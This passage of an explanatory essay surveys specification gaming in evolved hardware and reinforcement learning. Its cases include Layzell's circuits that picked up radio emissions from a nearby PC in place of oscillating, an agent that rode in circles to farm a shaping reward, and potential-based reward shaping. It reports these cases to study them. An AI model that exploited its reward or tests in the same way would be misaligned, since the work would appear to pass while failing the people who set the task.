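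He also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The former best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and performance fully recovered after 100 more generations. The circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Measurements showed that the tone discriminator got gradually worse as the temperature changed, rather than failing outright. It would still have made a poor product, since the normal range for a conventional microprocessor is −20 to 80°C, according to Davidson. Two accounts describe the problem as more severe. Lehman and colleagues say that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, and Taubes writes that a change of a few degrees, or a move to another chip, would stop Thompson's circuits from working.

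### Why this is not specification gaming

Thompson's circuit told two tones apart, as he wanted, so this wasn't specification gaming in the strict sense. Its use of odd physics wasn't cheating either, because he had set up the experiment to permit it. But the circuit relied on conditions that nobody had specified. It wasn't robust, and neither the fitness function nor the test conditions required it to be.

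Thompson's circuit and GenProg's bad patches both passed every test and then failed in conditions that no test covered, but their designers had different aims. A program's users want it to handle new files from the first day, and a patch that deletes the relevant code fails them. Thompson's circuit kept working in the laboratory when he sent it single pulses and frequencies it had never received before. But a manufacturer who had run the same search to sell thousands of copies would have good reason to call the result a failure.

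*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a paper from Bell Labs, describes a case that comes closer to gaming. The experiment also used FPGAs, and its goal was to evolve circuits that switched on and off at a chosen frequency. The evolved circuits satisfied the fitness goal by aliasing, meaning they ran at a multiple of the target frequency that the measurement did not distinguish from the target. For example, an instrument that samples a 1 kHz square wave every half millisecond reads high, low, high, low. A 3 kHz wave gives the same readings because it switches three times between samples instead of once. Like Thompson's circuit, these oscillators were also sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip.

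### Evolving for robustness

In his 1996 paper, Thompson proposed fixing this by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and rewarding it for working on all of them. The chips could run in parallel, so this need not take longer. He wasn't certain it would work, since no set of tests could include every condition, but he thought evolution might find a general solution more easily than one specialized for each chip.

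Taubes reports that by 1998 Thompson had a British government grant and five chips. The chips came from different factories, and a few were the equivalent of factory seconds. Thompson varied their temperatures drastically and named the apparatus the Evolvatron. He set out the approach in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and returned to it with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, 1999) argued that conventional methods never consider most of the possible circuits. Thompson judged that unconventional evolved circuits with practical uses were in sight.

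The circuit was small partly because it used peculiarities of one piece of silicon. The plan to test candidates on many chips works against this, because it penalizes any candidate that relies on one chip's peculiarities and leaves evolution only the effects that all the chips share.

### Replications on modern chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after these experiments, and manufacturers kept the configuration formats of later chips secret. Researchers could no longer tell what each configuration bit did, so this line of work almost stopped for two decades. It became possible again when engineers decoded the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA.

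In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used that chip to repeat an earlier experiment in which Thompson evolved a slow oscillator. Their fitness function rewarded circuits whose pulse count over one second was close to a target. The best circuit held a high voltage that dipped at irregular intervals, and each recovery from a dip counted as a pulse. This gave the right count even though the pulses were irregular, but in later measurements the count was off by as much as 100 pulses per second.

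They then loaded the circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third ran at a very different frequency, around 30 kHz. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose sharply and then the output dropped to zero, but it recovered when the chip cooled. An oscillator they had designed by hand also varied, running at between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz on four supposedly identical chips, so some of this variation is not due to evolution.

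A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan, 2022) reported evolving the tone discriminator itself on an iCE40, with a set-up that could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as fast as previous approaches. *Evolution in Materio* describes a looser variant, a discriminator for 100 Hz and 5 kHz that used a physical material instead of an FPGA. Some of the attempts failed.

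Later work has mostly taken up parts of Thompson's idea. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) keeps the feedback loops, still uses no clock, and evolves the function of each cell. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) cites Thompson as a predecessor but replaces the evolutionary search with a trained neural network that configures the circuit. The circuit's gates settle into ordinary logic, so it can be formally verified, which would not have been possible for a circuit whose timing depended on an unknown property of the chip.

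### Neither a speech recognizer nor a radio

Thompson evolved a follow-up circuit to tell the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart, and popular accounts often mistakenly describe the tone discriminator as a speech recognizer. Davidson's article opens with a demonstration of the speech circuit and then discusses the tone discriminator's 32 cells and temperature range, so readers can easily confuse the two.

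The evolved radio came from a separate experiment by Bird and Layzell, which Dharna and colleagues describe as its own case, though others call Thompson's circuit a radio. Thompson's circuit received its tones through a wire, and the electromagnetic coupling he suspected was between neighboring cells on the chip. Taubes reports that some of Thompson's other circuits picked up activity from the computer running the genetic algorithm. At a public demonstration, Thompson slightly changed the program on that computer, and the circuit he was showing failed.

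## The evolved radio, 1998 to 2002

Paul Layzell, Thompson's colleague at the University of Sussex, wanted evolved circuits that he could take apart and measure. In 1998 he described a board he had built for this purpose, the evolvable motherboard, and over the next few years he evolved logic gates and oscillators on it. Some of these circuits worked only because of laboratory equipment that he hadn't considered part of the experiment, such as an oscilloscope or, in the best-known case, nearby computers.

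### The evolvable motherboard

The motherboard is a triangular grid of 48 by 48 wires, with electronic switches that can connect one wire to another. Up to six plug-in boards hold the components, which can range from single transistors to complete chips. The motherboard has about 1,500 switches, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. A PC can set all the switches in less than a millisecond.

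Layzell calculated that the switches allowed about 10⁴²⁰ different circuits, most of them useless. A random string of bits closes about half the switches, which connects almost all the wires to each other and shorts out the components. He therefore biased the search toward open switches, at first by making mutation open them more often than it closed them.

A closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance. The resistance protected the board from short circuits. Any short between the power lines had to pass through at least two switches, so a 2.5-volt supply could drive no more than 2.5 ÷ (50 + 50) = 0.025 amperes through them, about the most a switch can tolerate.

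The search could also use the switches' resistance to improve a circuit. In one early run, Layzell supplied a poor design for a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is low when its input is high and high when its input is low. The design's score tripled in 470 generations, mainly because the search connected several switches in parallel between the transistor and the 0-volt line, which gave the current more paths and so lowered the resistance.

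### A logic gate that needed an oscilloscope

Layzell next used the search to evolve a NOT gate from scratch with two transistors. Each candidate received 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order, and it scored well if its output was much higher for low inputs than for high ones. No circuit scored consistently above zero for about 2,000 generations, but a nearly perfect gate then evolved within about 50 more generations.

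The finished gate didn't use the 0-volt line. Current that enters a circuit has to leave it somewhere, so the gate shouldn't have worked. Layzell found that the current was leaving through the oscilloscope he had attached to watch the output, and the gate stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. An oscilloscope has a very high input resistance, here 10 million ohms, to disturb the circuit as little as possible. With a 2.8-volt supply, that resistance lets through less than a third of a millionth of an ampere, which was enough for the gate.

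Bird and Layzell report that the gate also worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, which confirmed the explanation. The gate scored almost the same when Layzell swapped its transistors for others, so it didn't depend on those particular ones. A later NOT gate, evolved with ten transistors available, did not need the oscilloscope.

### An oscillator without capacitors

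To keep time in an oscillator, designers usually use a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which limits how fast the charge drains. Slow oscillations need a large time constant, which is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so manufacturers generally fit them outside it, at some expense. Layzell set out to evolve an oscillator that ran at a precise frequency, 25 kHz, without capacitors.

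One cycle at 25 kHz lasts 40 microseconds. Every wire, switch and transistor has a little stray capacitance, so suppose, for illustration, that a circuit could use 10 picofarads of it. A time constant of 40 microseconds would then need a resistance of

(40 × 10⁻⁶ seconds) ÷ (10 × 10⁻¹² farads) = 4,000,000 ohms

and a closed switch on the motherboard has about 50. Thompson's tone discriminator had already shown, though, that evolution could get slow timing out of fast parts.

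Layzell gave the search ten bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. Such a transistor amplifies only while its voltages stay within a narrow range. Outside that range it is fully off or fully on, and a small change at its input barely changes its output. To keep oscillating, a circuit must feed an amplified copy of its output back to its input, so every transistor in that loop must be within its working range at the same time.

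Logic gates make oscillation much easier to achieve. Three NOT gates in a ring have no stable state, because a signal that passes through all three comes back reversed, so the ring normally starts oscillating as soon as it has power. A random network of transistors usually stays at a constant voltage. If each of three transistors had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of being in its working range, all three would be in range in only one network out of a million, and they would still need the right connections.

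Layzell's preliminary runs rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. When nothing in the population oscillated, the search had no basis for selection, so he added the credit for noise.

### How the score worked

After loading a circuit, the PC waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle, then took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds, one every 100 microseconds. Loading, waiting and measuring took about 8 milliseconds, compared with five seconds for each candidate in Thompson's experiment.

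One instrument measured the strength of the output. Another, a frequency-to-voltage converter, produced a steady voltage proportional to the frequency. It gave 3 volts at 25 kHz, up to a maximum of 6 volts, and responded only to signals stronger than 10 millivolts. Because the converter measured the frequency directly, it avoided the aliasing that had produced misleading results in the Bell Labs experiment.

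The fitness function was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or less

Here a is the amplitude and f the frequency, both averaged over the 20 readings. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are f_min and f_max, and f_target is 25 kHz.

The amplitude a got evolution started by rewarding any output. The ratio f_min/f_max rewards a constant frequency. It equals 1 if all 20 readings agree and 0.1 if the highest is ten times the lowest. The expression in the last pair of parentheses measures closeness to the target. It rises from zero at 0 Hz to 25,000 at 25 kHz, then falls back to zero at 50 kHz, the top of the converter's range.

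Bird and Layzell also use k for the converter's constant, which was 3 volts ÷ 25,000 Hz, or 0.12 millivolts per hertz. A perfectly steady 25 kHz signal therefore scores 3 points plus its amplitude in volts.

Layzell set the 60 Hz limit to exclude mains hum, the 50 Hz signal that British power lines induce in nearby wiring. Without the limit, a circuit could have earned credit for frequency by picking up the hum. He had foreseen that an outside signal might look like oscillation, but the limit blocked only frequencies below 60 Hz.

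The following circuits are invented to show how the formula ranks different kinds of output:

| Circuit | Amplitude | Range of frequency readings | Average frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise too faint for the converter | 0.005 V | none | none | 0.005 |
| Noise amplifier | 0.04 V | 4 to 40 kHz | 15 kHz | 0.22 |
| Steady oscillator, wrong frequency | 0.20 V | 10 kHz throughout | 10 kHz | 1.40 |
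| Receiver of an outside signal | 0.03 V | 23.8 to 25.2 kHz | 24.5 kHz | 2.81 |
| Oscillator on target | 0.12 V | 24.9 to 25.1 kHz | 25.0 kHz | 3.10 |

The receiver's score is 0.03 + 0.00012 × (23.8 ÷ 25.2) × 24,500, or about 2.81. That is 91% of the score of the oscillator at the target frequency, and twice the score of a working 10 kHz oscillator. Layzell's algorithm selected parents by rank, so a receiver could have been the most likely parent until a well-tuned oscillator appeared.

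The credit for noise adds almost nothing to the receiver's score, which would still be 2.78 without the term *a*. The credit probably mattered earlier in the run. The converter registers nothing below 10 millivolts, so circuits' scores differ only by amplitude, and selection favors circuits that amplify whatever is on their wires. Once a steady outside signal passes 10 millivolts, its frequency starts to count, and the score can jump from about 0.01 to more than 2. The same credit helped the search reach real oscillators, so Layzell couldn't simply have left it out.

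The short test mattered more to the final score. A 25 kHz signal completes 50 cycles in 2 milliseconds, enough to measure its frequency but not to tell whether it stays constant. If the readings had covered a longer period, and the received signal had varied between 12 and 38 kHz over that time, the ratio would have fallen to 0.32 and the receiver's score to about 1.

### Ten oscillators and some receivers

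Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequency.

Bird and Layzell had difficulty finding out how the oscillators worked. Thompson had once evolved, in simulation, a slow oscillator that combined two fast signals of slightly different frequencies. Signals at 1,000 and 1,025 kHz, for example, drift in and out of step 25,000 times a second. Bird and Layzell probed a typical circuit and found that it did not use this method. When they replaced its transistors with others of the same model, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, but the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. They suspected the switches,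 which they could probe only from the outside, even on this board.

The unstable circuits with high scores, which Bird and Layzell took to be receivers, had weak output signals of 10 to 50 millivolts. Their frequency fluctuated rapidly on an oscilloscope but was stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

All these signals were below the 100 millivolts that Layzell required of a successful oscillator. He applied that minimum when counting successes, but the fitness function did not include it. If the function had given no credit for the frequency of signals below 100 millivolts, the receiver in the table would have scored 0.03. That change might only have delayed the problem, since a receiver with more amplification could pass 100 millivolts, and neither the fitness function nor the success criterion depended on where a signal came from.

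### The evidence that they were receivers

A radio receiver needs an aerial. Because a small aerial collects very little energy, the receiver also needs a high input impedance, which means that its input draws very little current. The paper traces both to the motherboard. The circuits used the metal tracks printed on the board as an aerial, and these tracks led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. In the genotype, an open switch represents no connection, but in the physical circuit it provided an input sensitive enough to respond to the fields in the room.

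Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance with a simple test. When a person brought a hand close to the board, the output voltage of many of the non-oscillating circuits rose. It stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was grounded. An electrometer, an instrument that detects electric charge, responds in the same way.

This test supports the claim about impedance, but it doesn't show that the fluctuating signal came from a PC. The paper does not describe switching the computers off, shielding the board or matching the signal to something a PC emitted. It says that it "seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals. The researchers may have done more than they published. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002), a magazine report based partly on interviews, mentions exhaustive testing that identified one long track as the antenna.

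The explanation is plausible in any case, because a PC loaded every circuit and recorded every score. At least one PC was therefore always running near the board, and its emissions were about as dependable during the search as the power supply.

The circuits picked up "radio" signals only in a loose sense. A high score required a signal near 25 kHz, which has a wavelength of 12 kilometers. At that wavelength, a circuit a few meters from a computer responds mainly to the local electric and magnetic fields around the computer, and much less to waves that travel away from it. The circuit still acted as a simple receiver by picking up a distant signal and amplifying it.

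Bird and Layzell don't say how many circuits behaved like this, or whether they came from the ten runs that failed to produce an oscillator. Press accounts describe only one such circuit. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), it became a radio while a few others oscillated properly. Graham-Rowe describes a single winner after several thousand generations and doesn't mention the successful oscillators.

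Editors changed a sentence in the 2003 article by Bird and colleagues so that the researchers seemed to have connected the aerial themselves "to create the evolved radio". The journal later printed a correction restoring the statement that the circuits had done this.

Bird guessed in 2002 that one sudden mutation had probably made reception possible. The score could jump, which would fit either that explanation or a series of small increases in amplification, since these would also have produced a jump when the signal passed the converter's 10-millivolt threshold. Comparing the receivers with their ancestors might have settled the question, as it had helped Thompson and Layzell with the tone discriminator, but the paper includes no such comparison.

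### The soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings. They stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering, so the disturbance that reached the circuit must have been tiny.

When the PC loaded the circuit again, the circuit oscillated whether the soldering iron was on or off, so the iron wasn't supplying the oscillation. But the circuit did not oscillate if the PC set the switches in a different order while loading it. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as an electric charge, that arose only with the original order.

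If they are right, the circuit had two stable states, one oscillating and one not. Loading it in the usual order started the oscillation, and a small disturbance from the mains could stop it for good. Unlike Thompson's tone discriminator, this oscillator had no input pulses to reset it. The fitness test couldn't detect the weakness because it measured each circuit a few milliseconds after loading.

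These circuits did oscillate, so they were fragile solutions to the problem Layzell had set. The receivers are the clearer case of specification gaming because they scored well without being oscillators. Bird and Layzell attribute both to the same process, in which an unconstrained search on hardware can exploit any physical property of a circuit's surroundings that affects it. They compare the results to organisms so specialized to an unchanging environment that they can't live elsewhere.

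### A new sense, like Pask's ear

Layzell told Salon that he reacted to the radio with "a mixture of respect and humor", much as when a child solves a common problem in an original way. In their 2002 paper, Bird and Layzell present the radio as a different kind of success, because they were interested in how organisms acquire senses that their ancestors lacked.

Bird and Layzell's biological example is the middle ear. In fish, a bone from the gill apparatus came to prop up the jaw. In four-legged animals it became a support that also transmitted vibrations, and in mammals two former jaw bones joined it to form the three small bones of the ear. Bird and Layzell call this process tinkering, after the biologist François Jacob. A tinkerer finds new uses for whatever old parts are at hand, while an engineer starts with a clear goal and gives each part a fixed job. Similarly, in the receivers,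 a circuit-board track became an aerial and an open switch became part of an input.

They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sense in this way. In 1958 Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulfate solution and passed an electric current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it attracts more current and tends to last, while a thread that carries no current dissolves. The total current was limited, so the more one thread carried, the less was left for the others.

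Pask could reward the system by raising the current, which let it grow more threads. The reward didn't specify where they should grow. Growth was also sensitive to temperature, vibration, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution, so any of these could affect whether the system was rewarded. In about half a day, Pask trained a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew other systems that detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

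Bird and Layzell list three properties that Pask's ear and the evolved radio share. Both devices exist in the physical world, their basic parts have no fixed function, and those parts respond to a wide range of influences. But Pask wanted his device to sense sound and rewarded it for telling sounds apart, while Layzell wanted an oscillator and got a circuit that scored well by picking up radio signals instead.

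The claim that the radio was only the second such device may be too strong. Some of Thompson's circuits picked up activity from his computer, and if they came to use it through selection, they would seem to qualify too.

### Could a simulation have produced it?

Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new sensor of this kind in a simulation is practically impossible. They call a sensor new when the device, rather than the experimenter, determines which of the countless influences around it are useful. In a simulation, the programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes the state of each sensor, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant because a model of everything would take too long to run. The search can therefore choose only from interactions that the programmer has already included.

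The later article by Bird and colleagues builds on Peter Cariani's work and explains the distinction by comparing it to letters and words. A robot with fixed sensors can learn to combine their signals in new ways, which is like making new words from a given alphabet. The Khepera, a small research robot, has eight infrared sensors and eight light sensors, each with 1,024 possible readings. However well its program combines those readings, it won't detect magnetism. Pask's dish could form a new kind of sensor, which is like adding a letter to the alphabet.

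Layzell's experiments support the practical argument. A designer simulating ten transistors would have had no reason to include the emissions of a nearby PC or the resistance of an open switch. The NOT gate worked in simulation when a resistor represented the oscilloscope, but someone first had to discover on the real board that the oscilloscope mattered. Even a simulation that included stray capacitance could not reproduce the successful oscillators.

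Physical robots offer the same advantage. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) discusses an experiment that evolved the tails of swimming robots in a water tank, which provided the interaction between tail and water that is hard to simulate. But the researchers had to make each tail by hand, and the experiment ran for only ten generations with three robots. Winfield also notes that such work can improve a backbone but can't evolve one from scratch, because people design the first generation and the search doesn't move far from it. Real physics alone is therefore not enough to produce something new. Layzell's board had the further advantages of parts with no fixed roles and tests that took milliseconds.

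A stronger claim in the 2002 paper, that only physical systems can ever construct new sensors in this way, is harder to defend, because a programmer who writes all the rules of a simulation does not foresee all their consequences. Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots drew energy from simulator errors, and Ofria's organisms evolved to respond to test inputs that he had not intended as a signal.

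Bird and Layzell could reply that Ofria's organisms already had a way to receive inputs, so they had found a new word rather than a new letter. But a similar objection applies to the radio. Layzell's transistors, tracks and switches obeyed the same laws of electromagnetism before and after the search. The aerial was new compared with a circuit diagram, which leaves such effects out, but a full physical description of the board would already have covered it. Whether a device has gained a new letter or a new word then depends on how the observer describes it. In 2003 Bird and colleagues more cautiously called it undecided and controversial whether pure computation can generate new basic elements.

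Other researchers tried to give evolution more to exploit in simulation. In *Untidy Evolution*, Miller and Hartmann added random noise to simulated logic gates as a first attempt at a world with its own exploitable "physics". In a related paper, they call these components messy and suggest that circuits built from them may tolerate faults better. The noise gives the search unplanned behavior to use, but the programmers still choose the kind of noise. Richer models also take longer to run, as Bird and Layzell had pointed out.

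Bird later described the radio to Salon as an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment that shapes how people approach a problem. This claim is more modest than the paper's, and the evidence supports it better. The radio shows that a search can use a part of its surroundings that the experimenters had not considered, but it cannot show that no simulation would ever do the same.

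In *Metasensor*, Braccini (2024) finds that researchers have done little to evolve physical sensors since Pask and Thompson, mainly because most hardware can't change its structure. He regards sensor evolution as a matter of degree and proposes a compromise in which a robot carries a broad set of physical sensors and software searches for useful ways to interpret their signals.

Some later experiments pursued similar results on purpose. *Evolution in Materio* describes evolving an oscillator with a saw-tooth output in a silicon-based material. In *Low-Cost Evolution in Materio*, Lenzie (2017) investigated whether a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, could evolve a simple electromagnetic sensor. But Lenzie chose the kind of signal in advance, so a sensor evolved this way would not be new in Bird and Layzell's sense, even if it worked well.

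## Rewarding partial progress or novelty when success is rare, 1998 to 2024

Layzell gave circuits credit for noise, a kind of shaping that probably helped the receivers evolve as well as the oscillators. Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into similar trouble in the late 1990s, and in 1999 three of them proved which added rewards are safe. Others stopped measuring progress toward the goal and rewarded candidates for novelty, which allowed different exploits.

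### A bicycle that went in circles

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle. The agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight, and its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) reports that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 meters. She blames the slow learning partly on the sparse feedback.

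Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, added a second task: riding to a target a kilometer away. An untrained agent would almost never get there by chance, so they rewarded the agent for moving toward the target. In their first experiments they didn't penalize it for moving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 meters in radius. It collected reward on the half of each circle that led toward the target and lost none on the other half. Circles of a certain size are also physically stable on a bicycle, which made them easy to keep up.

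If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, an agent riding in a circle with a radius of 30 meters earns credit for about 60 meters of progress per lap. After 17 laps, it has earned more credit than it would for riding all the way to the target, and it can earn more with each additional lap.

About 20 years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to balance and reach the target without any shaping.

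### The soccer player that stayed by the ball

The soccer story is harder to trace. *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a list posted on a web forum, describes a soccer-playing robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. Possession matters in soccer, so they rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as possible. The list cites a personal communication to Stuart Russell, one of the three researchers behind the 1999 proof.

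In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) describe a simulated team they evolved for the 1998 RoboCup, a soccer competition for robots and programs. They don't mention any such player, and the story may come from an earlier stage of that project or from a different one. The paper does show how they kept small rewards from dominating the team's evolution.

Each team's score combined six measures, listed here in order of increasing importance: getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the opponents' half, moving around, scoring goals and winning. Andre and Teller scaled the measures so that each outweighed all the earlier ones combined. Kicking the ball could change a player's score by at most a hundredth of a point, while a goal was worth a whole point and a win was worth 20 points more than a tie. A player that only vibrated beside the ball would have received a higher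 score than one that never reached it, but a lower score than almost any player whose team scored a goal.

They also made the opposition harder in stages. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. It then faced stationary players that kicked any ball that came close, followed by the 1997 champions. Only teams that scored against the champions went on to play each other.

The finished team placed in the middle of the rankings at RoboCup, with one win, one loss and one draw. It drew with a much better team by using an offside trap, which had evolved in the games against the 1997 champions. The designers hadn't asked for the trap either, but it helped the team do what they wanted.

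### Which bonuses are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to reward progress without changing which behavior is best. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an additional reward of

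F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Potential works like height on a hillside, where a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounting each bonus in the usual way, the bonuses add up to

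[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens between the second bracket and the third, and all the way along. After T steps, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as T grows. (If the task ends at some state, the designer sets the potential there to zero.) The bonuses therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy is still the best. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel along every possible path and therefore in the average over paths.

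Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy score highest in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that potential-based bonuses remain the only safe ones even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the environment.

### The loop in numbers

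A small version of the bicycle problem has four states in a loop, A, B, C and D, and a goal that the agent can reach only from C. The agent starts at A, three steps from the goal. B and D are two steps away, and C is one. The agent earns 3 points for reaching the goal, which ends the task. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The faulty bonus gives 1 point for any step toward the goal and subtracts nothing for a step away. For the potential-based bonus, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so Φ is −3 at A, −2 at B and D, −1 at C and 0 at the goal. The step from A to B then gives 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2 points.

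| Step | Faulty bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1.2 |
| B to C | 1 | 1.1 |
| C to D | 0 | −0.8 |
| D to A | 0 | −0.7 |
| C to goal | 1 | 1.0 |

Under the faulty bonus, an agent that goes straight to the goal gets 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (1 + 3) = 5.14. An agent that circles forever gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 on its first lap, and each later lap is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 times the one before. Its total is 1.9 ÷ (1 − 0.6561) = 5.52, which is more than it would get by going straight to the goal.

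| Policy | No bonus | Faulty bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 2.43 | 5.14 | 5.43 |
| Circle forever | 0 | 5.52 | 3.00 |

The potential-based bonus adds exactly 3 points to both policies, which is −Φ(A), and the goal keeps its lead of 2.43.

A designer could also try to fix the faulty bonus by making the goal worth more. In this example, a goal worth more than about 3.5 points would be enough. But if γ is 0.99, so that later rewards count for more, the goal must be worth about 48.5 points to beat the loop. An agent trained to plan further ahead is therefore more likely to prefer circling.

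Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tested a similar problem on a 20 by 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, had to reach the bottom right, and earned a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the direct route collects just over 30 points of discounted bonus, while alternating between right and left forever collects about 50. Over 100 attempts, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as it discovered it could collect bonuses without getting there.

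They then had the agent convert the same advice into a potential that it learned during training, and it learned faster than an agent with no bonus. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, later found that this method could change the best policy after all. The flaw doesn't affect the original theorem for fixed potentials.

A faulty bonus does less damage when the task itself is to keep going. Harutyunyan and colleagues also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. An agent could collect that bonus forever only by keeping the pole up forever, which is almost what they wanted. But a pole held perfectly upright would earn no bonus, so the ideal solution to the original task no longer earned the most reward.

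### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns which policies are best and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find them any sooner. For many common algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting the agent's estimates at the potentials instead of at zero. A good potential therefore gives the agent a useful first guess, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one.

The practical gains from potential-based bonuses can be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that they barely sped up learning compared with ordinary bonuses when a simulated humanoid robot was learning to run, although the results depended less on the size of the bonuses. Most successful robot learning has used ordinary bonuses without the guarantee, and many designers evidently find it easier to watch the robot and adjust the bonuses.

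The theorem also covers only agents that learn from a reward at each step, not evolutionary algorithms that score each trial with a single total. If every candidate starts in the same state and the shaping consists of potential-based bonuses, every total changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of candidates stays the same and the shaping doesn't help selection. The bonuses help reinforcement learning because they arrive before the final reward, but a single total doesn't record that timing.

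Layzell's circuits didn't move through a series of states that he could have given potentials. His fitness function added the output's amplitude in volts to a frequency score of up to 3 points, and the amplitude counted toward the total to the end. A perfectly steady oscillation at the 25 kHz target with an amplitude of 0.10 volts scores 3.10. An equally steady one at 24 kHz with an amplitude of 0.30 volts scores 2.88 + 0.30 = 3.18. The second ranks higher, although its frequency is 4% off the target, too far to meet Layzell's standard for success.

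Andre and Teller's scaling suits this case better than potentials. If Layzell had divided the amplitude by 1,000, the two oscillators would have scored 3.0001 and 2.8803. This would hardly have hurt the early search, because he selected parents by rank, and dividing every amplitude by the same number doesn't change the ranking of circuits with no measurable frequency. But the receivers would still have scored well.

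### Rewarding whatever is new

Shaping requires the designer to know what counts as progress, but in a maze, heading straight for the goal often leads to a dead end. Joel Lehman, who later led the collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, and Kenneth Stanley proposed an evolutionary algorithm called novelty search. It ignores the goal during the search and selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

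In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tried it on simulated robots in two mazes. A small neural network steered each robot for 400 time steps. The ordinary fitness function rewarded a robot for ending up close to the exit in a straight line. Novelty search looked only at where the robot stopped, and gave it a score of

novelty = (1/k) · (sum of the distances to its k nearest neighbors)

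where the neighbors are the stopping points of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier novel ones.

If k = 3 and a robot stops in a dead end 30 units from the exit, where many others have already stopped, its nearest neighbors might be 1, 1 and 2 units away, for a novelty score of 1.3. Another robot that stops in an empty corridor 80 units from the exit, with its nearest neighbors 20, 22 and 24 units away, scores 22. The ordinary fitness function ranks the first robot higher, but novelty search ranks the second higher. As more robots stop in that corridor, novelty scores there fall, and the search favors robots that stop elsewhere.

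In the easier maze, both methods found the exit in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. The harder maze had dead ends that came close to the exit, and the only route to the exit first led away from it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Search with the ordinary fitness function, which rewarded closeness to the exit, solved it in 3, no better than picking parents at random, which solved it in 4.

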